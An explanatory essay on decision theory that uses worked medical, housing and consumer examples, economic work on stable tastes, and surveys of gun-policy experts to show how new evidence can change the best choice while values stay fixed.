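# Why new facts can change the wise choice while values stay fixed

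## How utilities and probabilities combine into a choice

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. A student picks a degree without knowing whether it will lead to a job, and a doctor picks a drug without knowing whether it will work. Under the standard theory, expected utility theory, a person should multiply the value of each possible result of an action by its probability, add these products, and choose the action with the highest total. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that extra money is worth less to people the more they have, so a sensible gambler considers more than the amount of cash at stake. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, laid the theory's modern foundations. It is mainly a theory of how people should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* concedes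 at the outset that the theory often fails to describe how people actually choose.

The theory separates a preference between actions into values and beliefs, either of which can change while the other stays the same. Someone who learns a new fact may have good reason to do the opposite of what they did yesterday, even though they still want exactly the same things. This is an attractive explanation of why good advice changes with circumstances, but philosophers have criticized it on several grounds. Their criticisms are hard to judge without knowing how values and beliefs combine.

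### The four parts of the model

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) reduces the theory to four parts, written almost like declarations in a computer program. Its example involves a supply of penicillin and a sister with pneumonia.

- The outcomes. An outcome is a full description of how things turn out, as far as the person choosing cares. Here the sister lives or the sister dies.
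- The actions. The chooser can give penicillin or not give it.
- The utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the chooser values it: 1 if the sister lives, 0 if she dies.
- The conditional probability function, which gives the probability of each outcome for each action. With penicillin the sister lives with probability 0.9; without it, 0.3.

The expected utility of an action a is then

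EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the chooser takes action a. Giving penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Withholding it scores 0.3. The rule is to pick the action with the highest score, so the sister gets her penicillin.

Yudkowsky points out that the simple model has no chains of events, so each outcome has to include everything that follows and matters to the chooser. Suppose that saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. "She recovers and then the Earth disappears" is one outcome, with its own very low utility, and "she recovers and life goes on" is another. Nobody would give the penicillin in that case, but this doesn't show that her life was valued only on condition that nothing terrible followed, rather than for itself. If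 the chooser also cares whether she spends a week in agony first, "lives" is too coarse and has to be split into separate outcomes.

In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses "utility" to cover everything that moves a person towards or away from an outcome, including moral commitments and bodily cravings. Utility therefore need not be pleasure, money or self-interest, and a mother who knowingly accepts hardship for her children's sake can be maximising expected utility. Bernoulli's example shows how utility differs from money. A lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing is worth 10,000 ducats on average, yet a pauper who owned one would be wise to sell it for 9,000, while a rich man would do well to buy it at that price.

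### Utility and expected utility

Utility and expected utility are easy to confuse because both are plain numbers. Outcomes have utilities, while actions have expected utilities, which also depend on what the chooser believes. If the chooser discovers that the penicillin vial holds only water, the expected utility of injecting it drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the same as doing nothing, but the utility of the sister living is still 1. The 0.9 describes only the bet, since the sister will either live or die and neither outcome has a utility of 0.9.

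Yudkowsky uses the distinction between utility and expected utility against a familiar argument for universal selfishness. A philosopher claims that people care only about their own states of mind, so a mother helps her son for the sake of her own happiness. But a mother may die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, and then she gets no happiness from saving him. The philosopher replies that she still did it because of the importance she attached to that decision. Yudkowsky calls this a type error, a programmer's term for giving code the wrong kind of data. The original claim was about utility, or which futures the mother ranks high, while the reply is about expected utility, or why she chose this action. In the model, the chosen action always has the highest expected utility, whatever the mother cares about, so the reply doesn't support the claim that she cares only about her own state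 of mind.

The argument refutes that reply but doesn't rule out other forms of selfishness. A hedonist can still say that the mother was mistaken about what would make her better off, and Schwarz notes that hedonists do say this. No definition can settle whether they are right, because that is a question about human psychology.

In ordinary English, people "want" both the things they basically care about and the things they expect to lead to them. Someone may want their sister to live and want to give her penicillin, but only the second want depends on what penicillin does. In one of Schwarz's exercises, you want an invitation to a party, stop wanting it when you hear that Bob will be there, and want it again when you hear that there will be free beer. What you basically care about may have stayed the same throughout. The invitation has instrumental value, which means that you value it only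 because you expect it to lead to something else you value.

Some versions of the theory distinguish less sharply between outcomes and actions. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms are the theory's best-known foundation, kept the two separate. Richard Jeffrey, in 1965, treated an action as one more proposition that might be true, and used a single measure, desirability, for both actions and outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares the two approaches. Schwarz uses Jeffrey's approach but recovers the distinction by singling out the propositions that settle everything the person cares about. Their utilities do not depend on beliefs, unlike those of less specific propositions. Either approach therefore allows a core of values that does not depend on beliefs, at least mathematically.

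### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

The utilities of 1 for the sister's life and 0 for her death are conventional, and 100 and −50 would serve equally well. Utility scales are usually compared to temperature scales. It makes no sense to call 20 degrees Celsius "twice" as hot as 10, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Likewise, an outcome with utility 2 is not twice as good as one with utility 1.

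No choice depends on these conventions. If we replace every utility U(o) with x × U(o) + y, where x is positive, the expected utility of each action a becomes x × EU(a) + y, because the probabilities of the outcomes given that action add up to 1. This multiplies every action's expected utility by the same positive factor and shifts it by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities can change which choice is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking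 the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The theory therefore needs utilities that represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how the outcomes rank.

Preferences over gambles can show how much more someone values one outcome than another. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until they don't mind which they get. If they are indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That makes it 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if we set them at 1 and 5. Once we set the utilities of two outcomes, the person's preferences over lotteries determine the rest. This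 method assumes that the person already weighs lotteries by expected utility, and the theorems that justify this rest on further assumptions.

We can't use the scale to compare people. Two travellers who give identical answers about the lotteries get identical numbers, even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other sees it only as the least bad option.

### Two drugs and a possible allergy

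A doctor is choosing between two drugs for a patient with a dangerous infection. The only outcomes that matter are recovery, with utility 1, and death, with utility 0. Penicillin works very well unless the patient is allergic to it. The second drug is less effective but works equally well for everyone.

| Chance of recovery | Patient not allergic | Patient allergic |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 0.9 | 0.1 |
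| Second drug | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Whether the patient is allergic is what decision theorists call a state: a way the world might be that the chooser is uncertain about and that the choice does not affect. Write q for the probability of allergy. The chance of recovery on penicillin is then

(1 − q) × 0.9 + q × 0.1 = 0.9 − 0.8q

and because recovery counts 1 and death 0, this is also penicillin's expected utility. The second drug scores 0.7 whatever q is.

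Suppose a patient has no known history of allergy, and the doctor puts q at 5%. Penicillin then scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, which is higher than the other drug's 0.7. If a test then shows for certain that the patient is allergic, q becomes 1 and penicillin scores only 0.1, so the other drug is the better choice. The utilities are the same in both cases. The two drugs tie when 0.9 − 0.8q = 0.7, which gives q = 0.25, so the doctor should give penicillin below a 25% chance of allergy and the other drug above it. Changing the scale doesn't affect the choice. With recovery at 100 and death at −50, penicillin scores 79 and the other drug 55 when q is 5%, and the tie is still at 25%.

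Medicine has used thresholds of this kind for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should test for it, and how probable before the doctor should treat without testing. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the simplest case, where no further test is available. Let B be the utility gained by treating someone who has the disease, and H the utility lost by treating someone who does not. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

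1 / (1 + B/H)

The allergy example fits this formula if allergy is the disease and switching to the second drug is the treatment. Switching raises an allergic patient's utility by 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and lowers a non-allergic patient's by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The gain is three times the loss, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25% again.

The formula holds only if the utilities stay the same whatever the probability of disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that it often does not apply to the most common class of clinical problems, in which a health outcome is part of the definition of the disease. Their main example is recurrent blood clots. A patient counts as having the disease only once a new clot appears, and that clot is also the bad outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. The clot then enters the sum twice, once as a probability and once as a loss of utility. They propose taking the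 underlying condition as certain and asking how high the risk of a new clot must be before treatment is worthwhile. That threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of clots it prevents. Someone therefore has to separate values from beliefs by describing the outcomes and states so that nothing is counted as both.

Their revised formula also includes a weight for how much a particular patient minds the harms of treatment compared with the disease. If treatment seriously harms 2% of patients and prevents 80% of new clots, a patient who minds the harm and a clot equally should accept treatment once the risk of a clot passes 2.5%. For a patient who minds the harm twice as much as a clot, the threshold is 5%. When the risk is between those figures, the two patients should choose differently even though they agree on every fact, so a difference in choice can come from values as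 well as beliefs. The example of the two drugs is simpler than most real decisions because it has only two outcomes. Any two utilities that put recovery above death differ from 1 and 0 only in the scale's zero point and unit, so everyone who would rather live than die has the same 25% threshold.

### The claim and those who dispute it

The claim under examination is that a person's values and beliefs together determine their preferences over actions, so the same rule can produce different choices. The doctor always maximises expected utility, with recovery at 1 and death at 0, but prescribes penicillin for one patient and the other drug for the next. This example is enough to prove that possibility. The dispute is over how much of the variation in wise choices a fixed rule explains.

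The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory describes the first part as standard but contested. Lara Buchak argues that two people may agree on every utility and probability and still reasonably differ over a gamble, because they differ in how far they will risk a bad result for the chance of a good one. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether P(o | a) should count what an action indicates about the world or only what it brings about. In a few strange cases, the two readings lead to opposite choices even when the person's values and information are the same. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rivals to the theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), adds goods that nobody can measure against each other and probabilities that nobody can make precise, so there may be no single number to put into the formula.

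Opponents of the second part mostly accept the arithmetic but doubt that it describes real people. Some point out that under Jeffrey's theory the same preferences can fit two sets of beliefs that disagree even about which of two things is more likely. If so, a person's choices alone cannot show that their beliefs changed while their values stayed fixed. Others hold that some experiences change what a person values, so the old utility function no longer applies. Some philosophers, many of them followers of Aristotle, accept that a wise person chooses differently in different circumstances but deny that these choices follow any rule, however detailed.

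## The view that values stay fixed and the facts do the changing

People often change their plans without wanting anything new. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants chocolate and pockets their car keys to drive to the supermarket. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, so they take the keys back out and order a chocolate pizza. Those who think it is mostly the facts that change believe that many apparent shifts in values are really changes of plan like this one.

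### Means as shortcuts

In this example, the person values chocolate for itself, so chocolate has terminal value and appears in the utility function. The keys have only instrumental value, which we can measure by the difference they make to expected utility. Suppose getting chocolate has utility 1 and going without has utility 0. If the keys raise the chance of chocolate from 0 to 0.95, they are worth 0.95. After the earthquake they are worth nothing, although both utilities are unchanged.

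Yudkowsky points out that instrumental values appear only when we add chains of events to the simple model. If B tends to lead to C, however B comes about, someone who wants C can simplify planning by looking for a way to get B, without thinking through every possible sequence of movements from the sofa to the chocolate.

Yudkowsky says that instrumental values "live in" the structure of the conditional probability function. If a person's utility function is fixed, their beliefs about what leads to what determine how much they value each means to an end.

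Storing a value for a step like "getting into the car" is a shortcut that sometimes fails. Getting into the car usually leads to driving to the shop, but not if you get in by ripping off the door with a steam shovel. Programmers call this a leaky abstraction, a simplification that works until the details it hides start to matter. When they do, Yudkowsky advises throwing away the stored value and working out the expected utility of the actual plan.

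Yudkowsky thinks people make the steam shovel mistake in philosophy. They argue, for instance, that a creature that cared only about spreading its genes would starve unless it also valued eating for its own sake. By the same reasoning, drivers would never get into their cars unless they valued opening car doors for its own sake, which nobody believes.

### Two proverbs and one buyer

A proverb is also a shortcut that leaves out the conditions under which it works, so two proverbs can contradict each other. Someone who tells a friend to "look before you leap" in March and warns that "he who hesitates is lost" in June may seem to have no settled view of how to live.

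A buyer has found a flat that may have serious damp. For this buyer, a sound flat has utility 1, a damp one −1, and no flat 0. The buyer can buy at once, or wait a week for a survey that is free and always right. The flat is sound with probability p. If the buyer waits, somebody else buys the flat that week with probability d, which we assume is the same whether or not the flat is damp.

Buying now scores p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

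Waiting for the survey has a score of (1 − d) × p, because the buyer gets the flat only if it is still for sale and turns out to be sound.

| Chance the flat is sound | Chance of losing it by waiting | Buy now | Survey first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 95% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.855 |

In a slow market the buyer should look before leaping, but in a fast one hesitation is the bigger danger. The third row shows that confidence in the flat can also make buying now the better choice, even in a slow market. Buying now is better when p is greater than 1 / (1 + d). The buyer's utilities are the same in every row. On this view, a wise adviser judges p and d well and picks the proverb that fits.

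A change in values could also have reversed the advice, as with the two patients who minded the harms of treatment differently. If the buyer dreaded damp enough to give a damp flat a utility of −3, buying now would score −0.2 in the second row, and the survey would be the better choice even in a fast market. Someone who hears only the advice cannot tell whether the facts or the buyer's values have changed.

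### Stigler and Becker on stable tastes

Two Chicago economists, Stigler and Becker (1977), made the most ambitious attempt to explain changes in behaviour without changes in values. Their paper, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, takes its title from the Latin maxim that there is no disputing about tastes. Economists usually took the maxim to mean that an argument is over once it reaches a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker proposed instead that people don't argue about tastes for the same reason they don't argue about the Rocky Mountains: both "will be there next year, too, and are the same to all men".

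This goes well beyond the idea that one person's values can stay fixed while their choices change, since it also treats everyone's tastes as much the same. Stigler and Becker admitted that they could not prove it and asked readers to judge it by how much it helped to explain. They objected that "tastes changed" fits any behaviour after the event and rules out nothing beforehand, so an economist who accepts it stops looking for a cause. They called such assumptions "a convenient crutch to lean on when the analysis has bogged down".

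Stigler and Becker distinguish what people value from what they buy. In their model, a household values "commodities", such as the appreciation of music, which it produces from goods like concert tickets, together with time and skill. Utility is a fixed function U(Z₁, …, Zₘ) of these commodities. Each commodity has a "shadow price", the cost to the household of producing a little more of it. If a shadow price changes, people will buy different things even though U stays the same.

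Stigler and Becker use music as their example of a good habit that grows. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that listening builds skill. A practised listener gets more appreciation out of an hour of Mozart than a beginner does, so the same amount of appreciation takes less time, and the listener consumes more of it. In the decision model, the outcome of an hour of listening has changed. That is a fact about the listener, though the listener may not have learned it.

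Past heroin use has the opposite effect and makes euphoria more expensive to produce. Suppose a dose once gave ten units of euphoria and now gives five. A user who cuts back to eight units needs 1.6 doses instead of one, so heroin use rises while euphoria falls. This happens only if the user's demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning it falls little when the price rises. Stigler and Becker inferred that a tax on a harmful addictive good would reduce addicts' use only slightly, while a tax on a beneficial one would reduce it a lot.

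They explained habit by the cost of thinking. Gathering information and working out what to do both take effort, so it is often efficient to repeat what worked last time. Their example is a shopper who can search for the cheapest supplier before every purchase or stay with one supplier for a while. If a search costs C, the item costs p, and the supplier's price creeps up by a fraction δ with each purchase, the best number of purchases between searches is approximately

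√(2C / (δp))

If an item costs £10, a search costs £5 of the shopper's time, and the price rises by 1% per purchase, the shopper should search again every ten purchases. If the price rises by 4% per purchase, they should search every five. A shopper who learns that prices are rising faster should therefore become less loyal, even though their values haven't changed. One reason to follow proverbs is that working out p and d for every decision would take more time than many decisions are worth.

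Stigler and Becker used the same reasoning to explain why older people adapt less than the young to permanent changes in the world, even if they are no more attached to tradition. Older people have spent decades acquiring skills and knowledge that suit the old conditions, and they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new skills.

Stigler and Becker's account of advertising is the closest to the case of the doctor who learns of an allergy. John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertising creates new wants. Stigler and Becker answered that it changes what people believe about products, rightly or wrongly. People don't treat berries as food if they don't know whether they are poisonous, and they don't eat them to prevent scurvy unless they know that berries contain vitamin C. A successful advertisement convinces buyers that the same purchase will give them more of something they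 already wanted, such as health or prestige. Textbook theory gave firms in perfectly competitive markets no reason to advertise, because it assumed that their customers already knew everything. In Stigler and Becker's model, such firms do have a reason to advertise, and under some assumptions it grows stronger as competition increases.

Fashion looks like the hardest case, since people do stop wanting things like bustles and ouija boards. Stigler and Becker suggested that people want social distinction throughout. When others take up a new style, people who haven't adopted it lose some distinction and have to catch up. This would explain why fashions are strongest in goods that other people can see, such as clothes rather than car pistons, and that soon wear out, such as furniture rather than houses.

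### Whether stable tastes explain anything

An editor at the *American Economic Review* had doubts about the draft in April 1976, as shown by a letter printed in Freedman (2016), *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: George Stigler through Gary Becker's Eyes*. The editor and the referee liked the paper, and the editor thought the advertising section was its most original part. But the editor wrote that the sections on addiction, habits and fads did "not appear to generate any conceptually refutable hypotheses". The published version makes some predictions, such as the one about taxes on addictive goods, but several depend on how elastic demand is for commodities that nobody can observe directly.

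Stigler and Becker's main complaint about appeals to changing tastes was that they are arbitrary, and later critics said the same of their theory. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, quotes Tyler Cowen's objection that changes in household production may be just as arbitrary as changes in taste. Cowen saw little difference between supposing that listening makes music better at producing relaxation and supposing that it increases the taste for music. Joel Sobel added that the economist is free to choose the skills, the production functions and even the commodities. Jacobs concludes that the theory is practically irrefutable, and therefore no improvement on the claim that tastes change arbitrarily.

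Jacobs cites a 1981 mathematical result by Frans Spinnewyn that Stigler and Becker's approach is equivalent to a model in which past consumption changes how much utility a person gets from consuming now, provided the person foresees this effect. An economist can turn one description into the other by redefining prices and wealth, and so cannot tell from purchase data alone whether the listener has gained a skill or a taste.

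The best answer is to look for evidence other than the purchases. This is fairly easy for advertising. A researcher can ask shoppers what they think the berries contain, tell half of them about the vitamin C, and see whether those shoppers buy more. If they do, a measured change in belief can explain the change in behaviour. Music is harder, but a researcher could test whether listeners have become better at following a fugue, without asking whether they enjoy it. Improvement would support the skill explanation, though it wouldn't rule out a change in taste as well. Cowen's objection therefore weakens the claim that tastes never change more than it weakens the claim that new information often changes behaviour without changing tastes.

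Smoking is a useful case because we know when the new information arrived. Becker and his colleague Kevin Murphy pointed out in 1988 that the proportion of Americans who smoked fell after evidence of the harm became widely known. They took this to show that people respond rationally to new information even about an addictive good. A later study of cigarettes, *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found earlier statistical support for their theory very fragile, but its own test gave strong evidence of forward-looking behaviour. Consumption dropped after states had passed tax increases but before the increases took effect, as smokers adjusted to the price they expected. This is evidence against the idea that addicts cannot plan, but smokers who expected their own tastes to change might have cut down too.

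Several economists found the idea of the rational addict hard to believe. Jacobs reports that Gordon Winston, Thomas Schelling and George Akerlof all described addicts as torn between short-term and long-term interests, and took some addicts' willingness to enter rehabilitation as a sign that they were unhappy with their lives. Becker replied in 1992 that a choice can be the best available at the time and still turn out badly, since nobody knows in advance how addictive the next cigarette will be for them. This explains regret better than it explains why an addict who knows exactly what the next cigarette will do, and wants not to want it, smokes it anyway.

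Frank Knight, who had taught Stigler at Chicago, rejected the assumption of fixed wants half a century earlier. Knight (1922), in *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, argued that wants by nature change and grow, and that people chiefly want "more, and better wants". Someone who goes to the opera because they feel they ought to like it is trying to acquire a taste, which is hard to describe in a theory that starts from fixed tastes. A defender of stable tastes can answer that the person's fixed value is to be cultivated, and that going to the opera is a means to it. Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, gave a similar answer, treating past experiences and social influences as two stocks of capital that affect what people get out of their choices. The answer works as long as the person's idea of cultivation stays the same. If that idea grows too, as Knight expected, the fixed utility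 function has to cover ideals the person has not yet heard of, and it can hardly be said to describe what they value now.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

The distinction between means and ends is also useful when two people disagree. Yudkowsky's example is gun control. Two people who both think crime is bad can disagree about whether a ban would reduce or increase it. He doubts that the two sides in arguments about female circumcision share an end in this way, such as treating women fairly or making them happy, and disagree only about how to achieve it. In angry arguments, people often miss the difference between these two kinds of disagreement, and each side decides that the other is made up of sociopaths.

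Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, have tested the gun control example. In *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts*, Smart, Morral and Schell (2021) asked 173 experts to rate 19 policies and to estimate their effects on ten outcomes, including suicides, homicides, hunting and the right to bear arms. The experts fell into a permissive group of 26 and a restrictive group of 147. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median permissive expert gave a ban on assault weapons and high-capacity magazines a 1, and the median restrictive expert gave it a 5.

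To find out why, Smart and colleagues tried to predict each expert's ratings from that expert's own estimates. Suppose people rate a policy by adding up its expected effects, each multiplied by a weight for how much it matters. One set of weights should then predict both groups' ratings if the groups differ only in their beliefs, but each group will need its own set if they differ in their values. The researchers found that the differences in ratings came almost entirely from differences in the estimates. Reducing firearm suicides and homicides mattered most to both groups.

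Some of the factual differences were very large. The median permissive expert thought acquiring a gun reduces the owner's risk of dying by homicide by 25%, while the median restrictive expert thought it raises the risk by 10%. If a law prevented 100 firearm suicides, the median permissive estimate was that 50 of those people would die by other means, and the median restrictive estimate was 4, so the same law would save 50 lives on one estimate and 96 on the other.

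The finding supports Yudkowsky's reading of the gun debate, with some reservations. Smart and colleagues warn that experts may skew their estimates to fit the policies they already prefer, in which case we could learn little about their values from the shared weights. Some of the "estimates" also look rather like values. The groups largely agreed about how gun taxes would affect deaths and crime, but the median permissive expert saw a moderate or major threat to privacy and the right to bear arms where the median restrictive expert saw none. Counting events could not settle whether a tax threatens a right. The first edition, by Morral, Schell and Tankard (2018), reached the same conclusion, but it isn't independent support, because the 2021 analysis includes the earlier survey's answers.

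Economists' disagreements seem to be different. In *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) surveyed 65 labour economists and 69 public economists at leading American universities, and found that their policy positions followed their values more closely than their estimates of economic quantities. They asked about 13 policy proposals, about quantities such as the effect of the minimum wage on teenage employment, and about values such as the importance of redistributing income. Only one proposal, a higher petrol tax, had at least three quarters of the respondents on the same side. The finding contrasts with Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that differences over policy usually come from differences over facts.

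Differences in method may partly explain the contrast. Fuchs and colleagues asked people directly about their values, while the RAND researchers inferred values from ratings. Fuchs and colleagues could also only ask about facts they judged relevant. An economist may oppose higher welfare benefits because of an expected effect that the questionnaire left out, and the same belief may make that economist less supportive of redistribution in general. A disagreement about facts would then look like a disagreement about values.

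Knight would have objected to separating disputes about facts from disputes about values. Emmett's (2006) *De gustibus est disputandum*, an imagined reply by Knight to Stigler and Becker, quotes a 1934 letter in which Knight reversed the old maxim about taste, writing that "only judgments of value can be discussed, facts as such not at all". His reason was that people who disagree about a fact really disagree about which evidence is good, which is a question of evaluation. This is true of many disputes about gun research. But judging that a study is unreliable affects a person's probabilities, while judging that a death matters less affects their utilities, so the two kinds of dispute remain distinct even if both involve evaluation.

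A direct way to tell whether people disagree about values or facts is to ask what they would choose if the facts were different. Yudkowsky phrases this as "Would you do X if Y?" For example, one could ask an opponent of gun licences whether they would accept licences that were certain to save a thousand lives a year. Someone who still refuses probably values something else, such as freedom, either for itself or for what it leads to. The same question can show that people on one side of a dispute have different values. A parent who supports circumcising a daughter only because she could not otherwise marry would drop the idea if she could marry without it, while a parent who thinks it right in itself would still support it. Yudkowsky warns that such questions can mislead, because people know their own values poorly.

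Changing the evidence is a stronger test because it doesn't rely on people predicting their own reactions. If two groups come to share the same estimates and their ratings of a policy converge, the dispute was mainly factual. If their estimates converge but their ratings don't, the groups probably differ in their values or in something else, such as their attitude to risk. If the estimates don't change, the result is unclear, since people often discount evidence that would embarrass them among their allies. RAND has since reviewed nearly 30 years of gun research. According to We Are The Mighty, a military news site, the review links safe-storage rules, waiting periods and age limits to fewer suicides and some reduction in homicides, while the effects of many other laws remain unproven. A new survey of the same experts could show whether their estimates for those three policies have converged,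 and whether their ratings have too.

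## How one update rule gives different choices on different evidence

Decision theory's standard rule for revising estimates on new evidence is called conditioning. When you learn something, you replace the probability of each state with its probability given what you have learned. A doctor who follows this rule with the same goals each time may still prescribe different drugs to two patients, or to the same patient on two days, because the evidence differs.

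### What stays fixed and what moves

The doctor choosing between penicillin and the second drug had a perfect allergy test, but real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test detects 90% of allergies but also gives a positive result for 10% of patients without one. If 5% of patients are allergic, then out of 1,000, 50 are allergic and 950 are not. The test is positive for 45 of the allergic patients and 95 of the others, so a patient who tests positive has a 45 in 140 chance of being allergic, or about 32%. It is negative for 5 allergic patients and 855 others, so a patient who tests negative has about a 0.6% chance of being allergic.

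Penicillin's expected utility is still 0.9 − 0.8q, where q is the chance of allergy. After a positive result it is 0.64, so the second drug, at 0.70, is better. After a negative result it is 0.895, so penicillin is better. A patient who tests positive probably has no allergy, but the doctor should still switch drugs because the 32% chance of allergy is above the 25% threshold.

We can see exactly what the test changed by splitting the probability of an outcome o according to the state:

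P(o | a, e) = Σ P(h | e) × P(o | a, h)

Here a is the action, e is the evidence, and the sum runs over the states h, which philosophers of science would call hypotheses. The terms P(o | a, h) are the recovery rates the doctor started with, such as 0.1 for an allergic patient on penicillin. Testing a patient's blood does nothing to alter how penicillin works in allergic people, so these rates stay the same, and so do the utilities of recovery and death. Only the weights P(h | e) move. Bayes's theorem gives them:

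P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e)

The prior P(h), here 5% for allergy, also stays in the calculation as the starting point for either result.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states two conditions under which learning a result changes only the weights. The result must not change how good any outcome is, and it must not change the chance of an outcome given an action and a state. The second condition would fail if people with weak kidneys often tested positive and also recovered less often on either drug. A positive result would then lower the chance of recovery even for a patient who was certainly not allergic. The doctor could repair the model by dividing the states by kidney health as well as allergy and giving a recovery rate for each combination.

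Further evidence can reverse the choice again. Suppose a patient who tested positive takes a second test of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's, and it is negative. Of the patients who tested positive the first time, an average of 4.5 of the 45 with the allergy and 85.5 of the 95 without it would test negative the second time. The chance of allergy is then 4.5 in 90, or 5% again, so the doctor should go back to penicillin. Someone who heard only the three recommendations might think the doctor was indecisive.

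### Planning in advance and choosing afterwards

The doctor could instead decide before the test which drug to give for each result. A complete plan like this is called a policy. With two possible results and two drugs, there are four policies.

| Policy | Positive result and recovery | Negative result and recovery | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin whatever the result | 0.090 | 0.770 | 0.860 |
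| Second drug whatever the result | 0.098 | 0.602 | 0.700 |
| Second drug if positive, penicillin if negative | 0.098 | 0.770 | 0.868 |
| Penicillin if positive, second drug if negative | 0.090 | 0.602 | 0.692 |

The two middle columns show the chance that a patient gets that result and then recovers. The best policy prescribes the same drugs that the doctor would choose after seeing the result, and this would be true whatever the numbers were. Write V(a, h) for the expected utility of action a in state h, and a(e) for the action that a policy assigns to evidence e. The policy's expected utility is then

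Σₑ [ Σₕ P(h) × P(e | h) × V(a(e), h) ]

Each possible result has its own bracket. The action planned for a positive result affects only the "positive" bracket, so the doctor can find the best policy by maximizing each bracket separately. Dividing a bracket by P(e) gives the expected utility of the action after conditioning on e. This doesn't change how the actions rank, so the action that is best in the plan is still best once the doctor sees the result.

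The same reasoning covers longer sequences of decisions. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn describes two ways to handle them. A person can score each complete plan, or start from the last decision and work backwards one step at a time. The methods are strictly equivalent as long as the only change between steps comes from conditioning on what the person has done and observed. Spohn also lists changes this method was not designed for, such as forgetting, brainwashing and acquiring a taste for wine.

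The agreement between plan and choice is a reason to condition. Suppose the doctor reacted to a positive result by raising their estimate of the chance of allergy from 5% to only 20%. They would then prescribe penicillin, against the policy they rated best before the test. Mongin (2018) explains in *Bayesian Decision Theory and Stochastic Independence* that Savage reached the same rule another way, by extending his theorem about preferences to people who have learned part of the truth and proving that their new probabilities obey Bayes's rule.

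The argument relies on expected utility being a sum with a separate term for each test result. Some rival theories score a plan as a whole, for instance by giving extra weight to its worst outcomes. Someone who follows such a theory may choose a plan before the test and have reason to abandon it afterward, even though they had allowed for the result.

### Why free evidence does not lower expected utility

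The policy table also shows that the test is worth having. The doctor's best policy with the test scores 0.868, compared with 0.860 for giving everyone penicillin, the best policy without it.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it whenever the evidence might change the choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the question he was answering through several philosophers, including the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who asked in 1931 why we prefer probabilities based on more data. A card lying face down has a 3/13 chance of being a jack, queen or king. If we notice a mark on its back, and know that only a fifth of marked cards are court cards, the chance becomes 1/5. Both figures are correct relative to the information behind them, so it is not obvious why we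 should use the second when we bet. Hosiasson gave an answer close to Good's, and in the 1920s Frank Ramsey had sketched a proof that he never published.

The proof takes one step from the formula for policies. Let G(a, e) be the bracket for evidence e when the person takes action a. Then

Σₑ maxₐ G(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ G(a, e)

The left side is the expected utility of looking first and then taking the best action for each result. The right side is the expected utility of taking the best single action without looking. Someone who looks can still take that single action whatever they see, so looking cannot lower expected utility. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing tax rates to maximise people's after-tax income. If each US state gets the tax regime that is best for its residents, the national total cannot be lower than under a single regime.

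The two sides are equal when the same action is best for every possible result. Suppose a patient's chance of allergy is only 1%. A positive result raises it to about 8%, which is still below the 25% threshold. The doctor should therefore prescribe penicillin either way, so the test is useless for this decision. With these error rates, the result can change the choice only if the prior is between about 3.6% and 75%.

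Good's theorem is about averages, so evidence can still mislead in a particular case. Among 1,000 patients with a 5% chance of allergy, 95 who are not allergic test positive and get the less effective drug, so on average 19 fewer of them recover. The test also detects the allergy in 45 patients, and 27 more of them recover than would have without the test. The net gain is eight recoveries, but the doctor cannot know beforehand which patients the test will harm.

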